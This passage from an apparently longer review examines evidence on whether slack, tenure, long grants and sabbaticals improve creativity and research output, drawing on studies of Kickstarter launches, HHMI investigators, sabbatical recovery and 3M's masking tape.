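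Some employees still thought creatively on very pressured days when they could concentrate on one activity for much of the day, without interruption, and believed the work was important and truly urgent. Amabile and colleagues called this being "on a mission." More often, meetings and unrelated demands broke up a pressured day, and the employee saw no good reason for the rush. On relaxed days, people tended to have ideas when their organization encouraged them to explore, and otherwise worked on autopilot.

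This suggests that an organization with a real deadline could cancel meetings and leave people alone with the assigned problem instead of giving them free time. That might recover much of the lost creative thinking, but it wouldn't lead anyone to work on a different problem. The diaries also recorded signs of creative thought, not its quality, so they can't show whether ideas from mission days were any good a year later.

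The employees tended to rate themselves as more creative on high-pressure days, when their descriptions contained less evidence of creativity. A survey that asks researchers whether deadlines help them think could therefore get confident but mistaken answers, as could one that asks people on sabbatical whether the leave made them more creative.

Moderate pressure may be better than none for some people. In 2006, Markus Baer and Greg Oldham published a survey of 170 employees in the *Journal of Applied Psychology*. They compared how much time pressure the employees felt in their creative work with a measure of each person's creativity. Among employees who were open to new experiences and had support for creativity from supervisors and coworkers, creativity was highest at intermediate pressure and lower at both extremes (an inverted U). But 170 people is a small sample for a curve that depends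 on two other factors, and the survey doesn't show how many hours or deadlines amount to intermediate pressure.

An inverted U also appears in research on slack. For *Is Slack Good or Bad for Innovation?*, published in 1996, Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati surveyed 264 departments in two multinational companies. They asked how badly a department's output would suffer over the next year if 10 percent of everyone's time had to go to unrelated work, or if its budget were cut by 10 percent. The less the output would suffer, the more slack the department had. Departments with an intermediate amount of slack reported the most innovation. Nohria and Gulati argue that slack lets people experiment, but that too much of it weakens discipline, so poor projects survive for too long.

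A single survey can't establish whether slack or innovation came first, since a department that innovates successfully may get a bigger budget and more staff. It also can't show whether 15 percent time is too much, because it measured how much a loss would hurt, not how many hours were free. The first question does, however, roughly describe how much output a department would lose by granting percentage time. A department that would lose a lot has little slack and, if the curve reflects cause and effect, would innovate more if it had more. The departments that would lose the least output by granting free time would then be the least likely to benefit from it.

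## Natural experiments: breaks, tenure and long grants

Surveys can't settle whether slack or innovation comes first, so economists look for natural experiments, events that give some people more freedom than others for reasons unrelated to the quality of their ideas. A snowstorm that closes a university is a nearly ideal example. Tenure and prestigious grants are much weaker natural experiments because committees award them to people who have already done well. But they involve professional researchers and last for years, so they are more like what a research organization would offer its staff.

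### University breaks and Kickstarter projects

In *Slack Time and Innovation*, Agrawal, Catalini and colleagues (2018) measured new ideas by counting project launches on Kickstarter, a website where people ask the public to fund a project in advance. Their data cover 165,410 projects from April 2009 to April 2015. Using the calendars of 200 leading American colleges, they compared launches in a city when a college within five miles of its center was on break with launches in the same city at other times, after removing nationwide week-to-week changes.

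They expected free time to produce more bad projects as well as more good ones. In their model, a project's value is the quality of the idea times the effort put into it, *v* = *qe*. Effort costs *ce*²/2, where *c* is higher during term because students have other things to do. The best amount of effort is then *q*/*c*. Kickstarter also requires a minimum effort *ē*, so people drop any idea with quality below *cē*/2.

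In the numerical example, *c* is 2 during term and 1 during breaks, and *ē* is 3. Students drop ideas with a quality below 3 during term but only those below 1.5 during a break, so they pursue some weaker ideas in breaks. However, they put 3 units of effort into an idea of quality 6 during term and 6 units during a break, which doubles its value from 18 to 36.

Cities had 0.024 more launches in a break week than they otherwise would have. Agrawal and colleagues describe this as an increase of up to 45 percent, relative to an average of 0.052 launches per city per week. That average includes thousands of places with no leading college nearby. The increase is only about 6 percent of the 0.396 launches that cities with a college on break averaged in those weeks. Agrawal and colleagues estimate that it amounts to 458 extra projects a year, out of roughly 27,500.

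The effect is small, but it seems to come from free time. Breaks at engineering schools coincided with more technology projects but not more art projects, and breaks at art and design schools showed the reverse. Launches didn't dip just before or after a break, which they would have if students were only shifting their launch dates. Projects that began the week before a break didn't raise more money during it, so students weren't just using their holidays to fund one another.

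Snow days are a better test because nobody schedules them. Weeks with a snow closing had 0.040 extra launches, almost as many as the 0.050 for scheduled breaks over the same years. Since a closing may last only a day, this counts against the view that long blocks are essential. Hardly anyone could think up a product, film a video about it and build a campaign page in one day, so many of these projects were probably almost finished already, and a free day may be enough to launch a project at that stage.

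Agrawal and colleagues then sorted projects into 15 groups by the money they raised. Breaks brought more projects in the lowest group and in the top nine, and fewer in between. The lowest group gained 0.009 projects a week, but the next one up lost 0.012, which makes the extra failures less worrying. The top seven groups together gained 0.030, more than the net increase across all groups. But the total amount raised did not detectably rise, because a few very large campaigns dominate it.

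Projects launched during breaks also had slightly larger teams, whose members listed a wider range of skills. Teams became more common among complex projects, while the change among simple ones was too small to detect. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to scheduling, since collaborators can work together more easily when their free time overlaps. They recommend that organizations give free time in continuous blocks and to several people at the same time. Shared time looks useful for complicated projects, but the study can't establish how much continuity matters. A break gives students more hours, longer blocks and free collaborators all at once, and the study had no group with the same number of hours scattered through the term.

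Kickstarter tightened its rules for design and technology projects in May 2012, requiring a working prototype and, for hardware, a manufacturing plan. In the following years, breaks brought relatively more projects in these categories than in others, including more team projects and more with funding goals above $30,000. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that screening limits the waste that free time can cause. They offer LinkedIn's employee incubator as a model, which gave projects 30 days and then up to two 30-day extensions if they made enough progress. The Kickstarter evidence is weak on its own, because a large funding goal is a sign of ambition more than quality, but it fits the card-tower experiment, in which people did best when they had to show something that worked before moving on.

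### What professors do after tenure

Tenure gives an American professor a job for life after a probationary period that otherwise ends in dismissal. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers 12,611 professors in 15 disciplines who got tenure between 2012 and 2015, from five years before tenure to five years after.

On average, professors published more each year until just before tenure. Those in laboratory fields such as biology and chemistry then kept up roughly the same pace, while those in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science slowed down. Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep had already found a decline among economics and finance professors in *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?* (2018), but the larger sample shows that biologists do not follow the same pattern.

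The turning point in output follows tenure rather than age, and it appears whether professors got tenure six or fourteen years after their doctorate. Tripodi and colleagues also looked at people from similar doctoral programs who moved to Europe, joined American government laboratories or had not received tenure by the end of the study. None of these groups showed the same abrupt change.

After tenure, professors published fewer papers that ranked among the most-cited 5 percent in their subfield and year, and such papers made up a smaller share of all their papers. A professor's most-cited paper also tended to come before tenure, whereas for scientists in general it is equally likely to be any of their papers, from first to last.

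Professors' work also became somewhat more novel after tenure. Tripodi and colleagues count a paper as novel if it cites journals that other papers seldom cite together. When each professor's papers were compared within the same subfield, the chance that a paper was novel rose by 1.6 percentage points after tenure. When papers in the same journal were compared, it rose by 0.7 points. Both increases were small, and novelty rose gradually with no obvious jump at tenure, so experience or age could explain them about as well as tenure.

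Changes of topic were more common. About two-thirds of professors took up at least one new topic in the five years after tenure and about a third dropped an old one, but almost nobody switched completely. Similarly, *Prizes and Productivity* (Borjas and Doran, 2015) found that winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, often moved into topics they knew less well.

The new topics don't seem to explain the lost hits. Among the roughly 5,000 professors who took up a new topic, papers on it did better than papers they published after tenure on their old topics. Before tenure, those old topics had produced the most hits of all. This suggests that some of them switched because their old topics were becoming less productive, although the comparison leaves out professors who tried a new topic and published nothing on it.

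Tripodi and colleagues warn that their results are correlations, and the warning matters particularly for hits. Everyone in the sample got tenure, which universities award partly for recent successes, and some of those successes were luck. The group's hit rate would therefore probably fall after tenure even if tenure didn't change anyone's behavior.

### Howard Hughes investigators

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to pay for three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised Capecchi to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put nearly all the effort into the third anyway, had good evidence by the 1984 renewal, and shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. Capecchi has said that the funding would have ended if the evidence had come too late.

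Azoulay and colleagues compared NIH grants with support from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI). HHMI typically appointed scientists for five years and renewed most of them at least once. Those it turned down received two more years of funding while winding down. The first review was lenient in practice; HHMI ended 15.5 percent of appointments there, and a scientist's output had no detectable effect on the decision. At the second review it ended 28 percent, and output mattered a great deal. This arrangement is close to the contract that Manso's theory recommends.

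HHMI picks people with outstanding records, so comparing them with ordinary grantees would not isolate the effect of its funding. Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but depended mainly on other grants, especially from NIH. They asked HHMI administrators what the selection juries looked for, then estimated each scientist's chance of appointment from measurable proxies for those criteria, such as highly cited papers as head of a laboratory and past NIH funding.

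Four investigators were too accomplished to match with anybody, and 45 prize winners had almost no chance of appointment. Dropping both groups left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners. Azoulay and colleagues then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled investigators. Their preferred method combines these weights with a comparison of each scientist's output before and after the appointment date, which removes any fixed difference in talent. The increases they attribute to HHMI depend heavily on the method:

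| Method | All papers | Papers in the top 5% | Papers in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output after appointment, unweighted | 52% | 108% | 162% |
| Output after appointment, weighted to resemble investigators | 25% | 67% | 126% |
| Change in output, unweighted | 19% | 34% | 44% |
| Change in output, weighted (preferred) | 39% | 55% | 97% |

The bottom-right figure is the famous one, which the paper also rounds to 96 percent. It is very imprecise because there were so few investigators, and the standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 23 to 215 percent. But under all four methods, the increase was largest among the most-cited papers.

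The effect also took a long time to appear. For three years after appointment, the investigators did no better than the weighted group of prize winners, and they pulled ahead only after four or five. A funder who evaluated them at three years would have seen no gain in citations. Azoulay and colleagues asked eight current and former investigators about the delay. Some had waited until their first renewal before branching out, while others had started on a new disease or a new laboratory animal right away.

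### Did HHMI improve these scientists or find them?

In an essay on the blog Nintil, José Luis Ricón argues that the 96 percent figure is implausibly high. Before HHMI appointed them, the investigators already averaged 8.5 papers in the top 1 percent, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners. By the end of the study, the most successful investigator had 144 such papers and the most successful prize winner had 38, even though there were five times as many prize winners.

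That last comparison is less damning than it looks, because one investigator had 73 of these papers before appointment and was probably among the four whom Azoulay and colleagues dropped. The general problem remains, though, because their statistical model accounts for only about 16 percent of the variation in who got appointed. HHMI's juries looked closely at each finalist's work and plans, and may have recognized promise that doesn't show up in counts of papers and grants.

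The Nintil essay compares this to choosing fund managers by their last five years of returns. Some managers with good records are skilled and others were lucky, and only the skilled ones keep doing well. If HHMI's juries could recognize skill that the statistical model did not capture, the most heavily weighted prize winners would include many who had been lucky. Their output of top papers would fall back afterward, and HHMI would get credit for the gap. The weighted prize winners did publish fewer highly cited papers over time.

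Azoulay and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, noting that universities nominated the candidates, so scientists with a taste for exploration couldn't apply on their own. The early-career prizes had similar juries, and before appointment the HHMI investigators and the prize winners were alike in the novelty of their topics and in the range of journals that cited them. Ricón replies that a university knows what HHMI likes and will nominate accordingly. Azoulay and colleagues concede that they can't rule out that the HHMI jury was good at spotting scientists who were about to become more successful.

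Of the figures in the table, 44 percent seems safer to quote than 97 percent because it doesn't depend on finding prize winners similar to the investigators. But it would still overstate HHMI's effect if the investigators were already improving faster than the prize winners.

Azoulay and colleagues also have evidence that the investigators changed direction after appointment. The investigators repeated fewer of their old keywords, used newer ones, and drew citations from a wider range of journals. The estimate for newer keywords, 0.027, appears to be a proportion, since Azoulay and colleagues interpret their other coefficients that way. The keywords would then be about 2.7 percent newer, or seven months on an average age of about 23 years, which is a modest effect. Ricón dismisses it, reading the estimate as 0.027 years.

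There are two other objections to using the comparison to guide funding now. First, the HHMI investigators are from the early 1990s, and the comparison was partly between three-year NIH grants and five-year HHMI ones, but according to the Nintil essay, fewer than a tenth of R01 grants, NIH's standard project grants, now run for three years or less. Second, HHMI gave its investigators a lot of money as well as freedom, and per dollar they published no more papers than scientists on NIH grants.

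### Why tenure and long grants point different ways

Professors had fewer hits after tenure, and HHMI investigators had more hits than their peers. The typical investigator was about to come up for tenure when appointed, and the prize winners in the comparison group were at a similar career stage. Many people in both groups presumably got tenure soon afterward, so the HHMI study comes closer to measuring what a long grant adds for scientists who are getting tenure anyway. The two findings could both be true if hits generally fall after tenure but fall less, or not at all, for scientists with a long grant.

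There are also good reasons to expect tenure and HHMI appointments to have different effects. An HHMI investigator faces another review in which past work counts, but submits only five papers for it, so publishing many safe papers doesn't help. A tenured professor's job no longer depends on any review. In the lemonade-stand experiment, people on a fixed wage explored less, and less carefully, than people who would share in later profits. Tenure is more like the fixed wage, and an HHMI appointment is more like the share of later profits.

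Tenure also comes without a research budget. The Nintil essay notes that tenure usually covers nine months of salary and none of the cost of equipment or assistants, so a tenured biologist must keep applying for grants. A mathematician can do without them much more easily. This may be why output held up in laboratory fields, where professors still had to answer to outside reviewers, and fell in most of the fields where a professor can work alone. The need for grants doesn't explain the loss of hits, which occurred in both kinds of field. Professors also take on more administration and mentoring after tenure, and those duties could crowd out good work as well as mediocre work.

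Citations might understate what professors achieve after tenure. Tripodi and colleagues compared each paper only with others from the same year and subfield, so newer papers were not automatically at a disadvantage. But papers published several years after tenure had had little time to be noticed, and unusual ideas may take longer to gain recognition than familiar ones. This bias may account for some of the decline after tenure, but it can't explain why the HHMI result differs, because it would also count against HHMI investigators, whose hits rose anyway.

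### A wider spread of results

All three studies offer some support for the idea that freedom widens the spread of results, with more failures and more great successes. The evidence is better for the successes than for the failures.

Azoulay and colleagues report that HHMI investigators published 35 percent more flops than the comparison group, with flops defined as papers that did worse, for their year, than anything the scientist had published before appointment. They see this as a sign of riskier work, and as hard to explain if HHMI simply picked the best people. But the investigators published more papers of every kind. Under the two weighted methods the paper applies to flops, the number of flops rose by 31 or 37 percent, while total output rose by about 25 percent, so an individual paper was only slightly more likely to flop. Before any adjustment, scientists in both groups averaged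 about 3.5 flops. Counting papers can also miss the worst failures, since a scientist may abandon a hopeless project without publishing anything.

In the tenure study, the spread is between professors. Their publication rates became more alike in the years before tenure, when everyone was trying to meet the same standard, and diverged again afterward in every discipline. Some professors more than doubled their output, and a very few stopped publishing. Overall, professors produced fewer hits after tenure. A wider spread is therefore not enough to produce more outstanding work, because the average can fall at the same time.

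### Funding people or projects

Supporters of person-based funding often cite the HHMI results as proof that it works. The Nintil essay points out that no major funder looks only at the person or only at the project. An applicant's reputation may sway NIH reviewers. Scientists with project grants have often done part of the proposed work before they apply, and they spend some of the money on other things, as Capecchi did. HHMI may turn down a talented person whose plans seem dull. Ricón guesses that NIH bases its decisions about 80 percent on the project, and HHMI about 70 percent on the person.

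The NIH Director's Pioneer Award resembles HHMI's program and lasts five years. An evaluation that the Nintil essay describes at length covered 35 scientists who won the award between 2004 and 2006. The evaluators compared them with HHMI investigators, unsuccessful finalists for the award and scientists with R01 grants, some of whom they had matched to the winners. Because citations can mislead, they also had 94 experts rate 1,923 papers for impact and innovation.

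The Pioneers and the HHMI investigators ranked roughly equal at the top, followed by the finalists, the matched R01 scientists, and then a random selection of R01 scientists. The finalists are the best comparison group because they came close to winning, but their earlier records were slightly weaker, so some of the gap may have existed before the awards, as with HHMI.

Spending the award money on randomly chosen R01 grants instead would have produced about twice as many papers and, in most cases, more total citations. A funder hoping for breakthroughs would care more about the number of outstanding papers per dollar, but the essay reports finding no figure for that in the evaluation. The Pioneers also did about as well as HHMI investigators, whose support lasts about 15 years in practice, three times as long. That casts some doubt on whether such long support is necessary.

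Among applicants whom NIH denied an award, 80 percent still did at least part of the work they had proposed, and 24 percent did all of it. They used other grants or worked without funding. Crediting the award with everything a winner produces therefore exaggerates its effect.

The American research institute IDA did a similar evaluation of NIH's New Innovator Award. Winners published in journals with higher impact factors than finalists did. But the evaluators counted papers from each scientist's whole career, so the difference may only mean that NIH chose the stronger candidates.

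Nintil's *Fund People, not Projects V* points out that choosing to fund people rather than projects is a separate decision from how long to support them, since a funder could pick a person and pay for a single year of whatever that person likes. Longer support doesn't have to cost more per year. At the NIH institute for general medical sciences, researchers who moved to a longer type of grant accepted budgets about 12 percent smaller on average, according to AAMC's *NIH Funds More Long-Term Grants*. The institute used the savings to support more people. Accepting a smaller budget for a longer grant is a mild version of the trade of money for freedom in Aghion and colleagues' model.

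There is also a theoretical case for funding projects. The Nintil essay discusses a model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues (2015) in which a funder gets the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and stopping the unpromising ones early. Ricón objects that the model takes the supply of projects as given. If scientists know that funders will cut them off early, they may never propose the slow, difficult ideas the funder wanted. Whether stopping projects early works probably depends on how soon a good project shows promise, which differs a lot between fields.

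Choosing people well takes time, and it brings in considerations that have little to do with science. Warren Weaver, who ran the natural sciences program at the Rockefeller Foundation for more than 20 years, advised its officers to visit candidates in their laboratories and get to know them personally. As a warning about character, he described a man who was almost certainly the world's leading expert on the genetics of oak trees but had no job because he swore violently and didn't bathe. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that NIH could easily copy HHMI on a large scale. HHMI's support includes detailed feedback from eminent scientists, who are limited in number. A public agency must also spread its money widely and defend its choices to politicians.

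Canada tried person-based funding with its seven-year Foundation Grants, which took up about a sixth of the national health research budget. The government's research agency later decided to end them, citing unequal success rates by gender, field and institution. Ricón looked for an analysis of whether the grants had led to better science and found none.

Better evidence would require funders to make some decisions at random. They could start with applicants near the cutoff, whom reviewers find hardest to rank. The labor economics institute IZA, summarizing a study of the long-run effects of European Research Council grants, suggests that ordinary peer review may not be the best way to choose among them, and points to trials of partial lotteries. IFP, an American think tank, wants the main federal science agencies to set up units to run randomized experiments on the agencies' funding rules.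 It also proposes testing "golden tickets," which let a single reviewer fund a project that the rest of the panel would reject.

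## Sabbaticals: matched comparisons and university records

Goltz and Sotirin report that American universities have tended to award sabbaticals for past achievement more than to help people who needed to develop. A simple comparison of professors who took leave with those who didn't would therefore suffer from a selection effect. Researchers have dealt with this better in studies of recovery, where they have matched people on leave with similar colleagues, than in studies of research output.

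### How much people recover, and for how long

In *Sabbatical Leave*, Davidson, Eden and colleagues (2010) followed 129 academics who took sabbaticals between 2000 and 2002 at ten universities in Israel, New Zealand and the United States. They paired each one with a colleague of the same rank, seniority, sex and department who was not on leave that year. Both filled in questionnaires a month before the end of the semester preceding the leave, midway through the leave, and midway through the first semester after it.

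| Average score | Before | During | After return | Colleagues who stayed, at the same three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 2.78 | 1.90 | 2.60 | 2.75, 2.76, 2.82 |
| Burnout | 2.36 | 1.28 | 2.17 | 2.30, 2.27, 2.23 |
| Positive mood | 3.38 | 3.63 | 3.30 | 3.24, 3.25, 3.27 |
| Life satisfaction | 3.66 | 3.85 | 3.62 | 3.49, 3.42, 3.35 |

Stress fell by 1.4 standard deviations during the leave, a very large change. (The standard deviation measures how much the academics differed from one another at the start.) Burnout, meaning emotional exhaustion, fell by 0.8 standard deviations. Positive mood and life satisfaction improved less, by about 0.35 and 0.25 standard deviations. The colleagues who stayed hardly changed, so the time of year can't explain the improvement.

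Most of the improvement was gone by the middle of the first semester back. Of the four measures, only stress was still clearly better than before the leave, and it had lost about four-fifths of its gain. Burnout was slightly lower than before the leave, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In a larger group of about 240 sabbatical takers, which included people without a matched colleague, burnout stayed 0.3 to 0.4 points lower after return. A small lasting benefit is therefore possible, but less certain without a comparison group.

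Davidson and colleagues also suggest that the leave prevented a decline in life satisfaction, because satisfaction fell among those who stayed and not among those who took leave. But the difference between the two groups' changes over the whole period was not statistically significant.

Some of the fall in stress is almost automatic, because the stress questions covered complaints such as having too little time to keep up with one's field, and an academic with no classes to teach will have fewer of these. Exhaustion is less tied to particular duties, so the burnout scores are better evidence that people were rested.

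Davidson and colleagues approached 819 people going on sabbatical, and fewer than one in six completed all three questionnaires. Academics who were swamped after coming back had the most reason to skip the last one, and their missing responses would make the relief look more lasting than it was. The participants also knew what the study was about. Their average age was 56 and 94 percent had tenure, so they were older and had more job security than the staff of most research organizations.

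The study did not measure research output. Goltz and Sotirin summarize it as finding better performance after the leave, but Davidson and colleagues only predicted this, reasoning that rested people who expect to do better probably will.

### Who recovered most

Davidson and colleagues asked people midway through their leave how closely their activities resembled their normal job, how much contact they had with their workplace, and how often they thought about it. Burnout fell by 1.38 points among the half who were more detached from their job and by 0.87 among the rest. The difference for stress was smaller but in the same direction. Only the more detached half was still significantly less stressed and burnt out after returning than before leaving.

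That last result is weaker than it sounds, because the two halves had nearly identical scores after return. Both averaged 2.59 for stress, and their burnout scores were 2.14 and 2.13. The detached half had improved more because it had started out worse. People under more strain may have detached more fully and so caught up with their colleagues. But people who are unusually stressed when a study begins tend to be closer to average later, whatever they do in between. The evidence for detachment therefore comes mainly from the leave itself, when the detached half did better on both measures.

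People who felt in control of their time also recovered more. They agreed with statements such as "I stop working when I feel like it," and their burnout fell by 1.46 points, compared with 0.81 for people who felt less in control. Participants answered these questions at the same time as the ones about their mood and exhaustion, so enjoying a sabbatical may have made them feel more in control.

Davidson and colleagues found that people who went abroad reported larger gains than those who didn't in a list of 12 "resources," including professional knowledge, energy, free time and support from coworkers. They had expected smaller gains, since moving to a new country takes effort. They had also expected people who went abroad to lose more when they came home, and these people did report more losses after returning than before leaving. But stress and burnout followed almost the same course in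 both groups, so the study gives no reason to pay for travel as a means of recovery.

For the resource scores, participants reported how much they had gained or lost *in the past few months*. Overall, gains tripled during the leave and then returned to about their starting level. Davidson and colleagues interpret this as losing the benefits, but someone who learned a great deal on sabbatical and then went back to learning at the usual rate would show the same pattern without having forgotten anything. Free time does disappear when a leave ends, but professional knowledge may not.

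### The search for an effect on publications

In *The Case for Sabbatical*, Mailey and Lee (2026) call sabbaticals the engine of discovery and innovation. Academics who have taken sabbaticals often agree. Ioppolo and Wooding heard this repeatedly in their Cambridge interviews, then looked for the effect in the university's records.

In the interviews, some academics described developing new ideas during sabbaticals. One had an idea for bringing concepts from intellectual property into anthropology, and used a sabbatical to learn enough to make the connection work. A historian of science with no track record in the area spent 18 months preparing a project on the papers of the Board of Longitude. The project led to a five-year grant, a series of publications, and one of the most visited collections in the university's digital library. The 18 months combined a sabbatical with a fellowship that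 paid for cover, so an ordinary one-term leave might not have been enough.

The way the researchers chose people favors such stories. Six of the 24 academics had won research prizes, and the researchers drew most of the other 18 from lists of publications that stood out, for example because they were often cited. The researchers could therefore ask successful academics whether a sabbatical had helped, but were unlikely to hear about unproductive sabbaticals.

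The records cover all 2,362 sabbaticals that Cambridge academics took from 2010 to 2019. The 1,319 people who took them produced 61,113 publications over the decade. Ioppolo and Wooding found that the number of publications per person did not rise in the years right after a sabbatical. The total number did rise, but the data contain far more first years after a sabbatical than fifth years, because many academics take another sabbatical within a year or two.

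They then looked at publications month by month. The university's system dated any publication without a known month to January 1, which created a false peak four months into the leave because most sabbaticals start in October. After removing those publications, they found signs of a peak in working papers. They also found a hint of an increase in books and chapters, which they suspect came from finishing old projects. Working papers are drafts that researchers circulate before formal publication, so new ideas might be expected to appear there first. But working papers are relatively uncommon, and they were one of five publication types examined.

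This analysis could easily have missed a real effect. The academics averaged about 46 publications each over the decade, or 4.6 a year. If every sabbatical led to one additional paper within three years, annual output would rise by only about 7 percent over that period. Books and articles take very different lengths of time to appear, which would spread even that small increase over time. Some academics also had research leave paid for by outside grants, which adds noise.

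Everyone in the data took sabbaticals, so the analysis compared the years soon after a leave with later years. If regular sabbaticals raise output in all years, by keeping people supplied with ideas or making heavy teaching bearable, this comparison would not show the effect. One interviewee said that research at Cambridge would be impossible without sabbaticals because administrative work had grown so much. Testing that would require comparing Cambridge with a similar university that had no sabbaticals, or following what happened when a university cut them.

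Ioppolo and Wooding also counted publications without assessing their quality. An academic who uses a leave to move into a new subject may publish less for a while and then publish better work. For the HHMI investigators, that kind of improvement took years to appear.

The university records are hard to reconcile with the claim that sabbaticals justify themselves through a burst of extra papers. The records cover more than 2,000 leaves, so a doubling of output in the year after a leave would have been difficult to miss.

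Smaller American studies, summarized by Goltz and Sotirin, also found less benefit than participants reported. Professors at the University of Alabama said that sabbaticals had improved their teaching and scholarship, but objective measures of both did not confirm this. Another study compared student ratings of 15 social scientists for a few terms before and after their leaves. The only statistically significant change was a drop in student satisfaction. Fifteen people are too few to show that sabbaticals harm teaching, but the Alabama result, like the diary study of time pressure, is a reason to be careful with testimonials.

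### The cost to people left behind

When someone takes a sabbatical, somebody else must teach their classes or see their patients. Clinical academics at Cambridge often don't take sabbaticals because they struggle to arrange this cover. People also help colleagues and students in ways that aren't scheduled, and an organization may not think to replace that help.

Kjelsrud and Parsa measured one such loss in their working paper *Mentorship and the Gender Gap in Academia* (2025). They used data on nearly all PhD students and their advisers at the top 50 American economics departments from 1998 to 2015 to study what happened to students when a female professor went on leave. These departments had so few women that one absence cut the number of female professors present by 40 percent on average.

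Women who were in the third year of their PhD at the time published less in the five years after graduating, by about a third of the sample average. Their chance of getting an academic job fell by 9.8 percentage points, or a fifth of the average. American economics students usually begin their own research around the third year, so this is a bad time to lose a potential adviser.

Male students in the same position published more and were more likely to stay in academia. Kjelsrud and Parsa describe the result as close to zero-sum in the number of jobs, but not in their quality. Fewer women took posts at top-ranked institutions, while the additional men took posts at lower-ranked ones. Kjelsrud and Parsa's explanation is that women depend more on female mentors. Even within the same department, year and field, female students were 50 percent more likely than male students to have a female adviser.

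These are very large effects for one person's absence, and the estimates are reliable only if the timing of leave was unrelated to how promising the students were. That is plausible, since third-year students had enrolled before the leave began and professors become eligible on a fixed schedule. But a professor with several strong students about to start their research might postpone a leave, and the estimates would then overstate the harm.

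The finding applies most directly to departments where only a few people provide a certain kind of support. A small research group may be similar if only one senior person can supervise a certain line of work. The break-even formula in the theory section understates the loss from that person's leave because it counts only the output that the absent researcher gives up. The formula is more accurate for someone whose colleagues can easily stand in.

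A leader's absence can also help an organization. Several American foundations pay for nonprofit leaders to take sabbaticals, partly so that other staff can try running things. The Caster Center evaluated a sabbatical program at four nonprofits by interviewing and surveying directors, staff and boards. It found the greatest and most immediate benefits among the directors who took leave and the employees who filled in for them. The test was a favorable one, because all four organizations had agreed to take part and each had a consultant's help. The Durfee Foundation's *From Creative Disruption to Systems Change* (2017) describes how the foundation's program, in response to participants' feedback, added money over the years for interim leaders and for the professional development of all staff. A leader's leave evidently placed demands on other staff that the original grant didn't cover.

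### Leave outside universities

An employer might also worry that people won't come back. CompassPoint's *Creative Disruption* (2009) reports a survey of 61 people who had taken nonprofit sabbaticals, of whom 77 percent were still at the same organization. Those who had left said the sabbatical was not the cause, though it had given some of them room to think about when to go. The survey had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether 77 percent is high or low. Durfee and four other foundations that fund such leave sponsored the evaluation.

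Schabram, Bloom and DiDonna interviewed 50 professionals about long breaks from work, nearly all lasting at least ten weeks, and summarized the results in *The Transformative Potential of Sabbaticals*, published in Nonprofit Quarterly. They divide what people did into recovery, exploration and practice. Exploration mostly meant travel and self-discovery, rather than testing research ideas. Practice meant work outside a person's routine, such as writing a book or trying out a new business.

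Thirteen people alternated between recovery and practice, and most of them returned to their old jobs with more confidence. Fourteen combined recovery with exploration and usually stayed on their career path, but often looked for a better position or a different employer. The other 23 did all three. Many of them had left abruptly because of burnout or a bad workplace, and this group was the most likely to change direction entirely.

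The people who changed most had often been the unhappiest beforehand, so we can't conclude that a longer or more adventurous break makes people leave. In HRD's *Give your employees a sabbatical. The ROI will surprise you*, Schabram argues that those who don't return would have quit anyway. That may be true of people who were already burnt out, but all 50 interviewees took a break, so the interviews can't show what they would have done without one.

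The participants were successful professionals, most with graduate degrees, who could afford a break that was usually unpaid and were willing to talk about it afterward. Schabram and DiDonna also belong to The Sabbatical Project, which promotes sabbaticals. In Harvard Business Review's *The Transformative Power of Sabbaticals* (2023), DiDonna writes about wanting to encourage more people to take sabbaticals and invites readers to describe their own in a survey. People whose sabbatical was a disappointment seem less likely to respond. The interviews are useful for learning what people do with months of free time, but they are poor evidence of how often sabbaticals go well.

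### How long, and how far from work

None of these studies compared leaves of different lengths. Schabram told HRD that the deeper benefits emerge at about six months, and that employees who ask for three months often want more later. These benefits are changes in how people see their careers, which a research organization may not want to pay for.

For recovery, how relief fades after a leave matters more than how long the leave lasts. If most of the relief ends with the leave, a second semester away probably extends it by a semester without making it more durable. Shorter, more frequent breaks might then do as much good for the same number of months away. Davidson and colleagues note that stress also falls and rises again around evenings off, vacations and other short breaks. A person who returns to the same overload will probably be exhausted again within months, so an organization with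 a burnout problem would do better to reduce the workload.

The useful length of a research sabbatical depends on what the person needs to learn. At Cambridge, people generally take one to three terms, and the interviews suggest that this is enough to read into a new area, set up a laboratory or finish a book. The Board of Longitude project needed 18 months of preparation before the main grant began. On a three-year horizon, that preparation would take half the time, which makes such a project hard to justify.

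There is decent evidence for separating people from their ordinary job during a sabbatical. Davidson and colleagues advise employers not to call or email people on sabbatical. Durfee goes further and, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review, prohibits all contact with work and all work-related activities. The evidence doesn't support extending that ban to research. In the sabbatical study, people who said they were developing new research ideas and working with collaborators had larger falls in stress and burnout than those who weren't. Schabram, Bloom and DiDonna's participants likewise wanted complete separation from work while they were recovering, but not once they had started their own projects. Rest and new ideas therefore conflict less than they seem to, as long as the new work differs from the old job and nobody from the office contacts the person on leave.

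Students are the difficult exception. Harvard requires professors on leave to keep advising their students, which makes it harder for the professors to detach but may prevent some of the harm that Kjelsrud and Parsa found. A research organization could instead name a substitute who shares the supervision with the regular supervisor for about a month before the leave begins.

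## Company histories: 3M and Google

People most often cite 3M and Google as proof that percentage time works, and both companies credit famous products to it. For several of these products, the inventors have described how the work came about, and their accounts don't always match the company's.

### Masking tape came before the rule

3M's *McKnight principles*, an article on the company's Canadian website, lists masking tape among the results of 15 percent time. But according to 3M's 2002 history, the tape came first and the rule grew out of its success. Richard Drew was testing a new waterproof sandpaper at a car-body shop when he heard painters swearing at the tape they used for two-tone paint jobs. The tape either pulled off the fresh paint or left adhesive on the car. Drew promised them something better without knowing how to make it. He had been experimenting for some weeks when William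 McKnight, who ran the company, ordered him back to the sandpaper. Drew carried on anyway, and the tape went on sale in 1925.

So Drew's case is evidence that a stubborn employee can invent something valuable without protected time. We don't know how many of his colleagues got a similar order and obeyed it.

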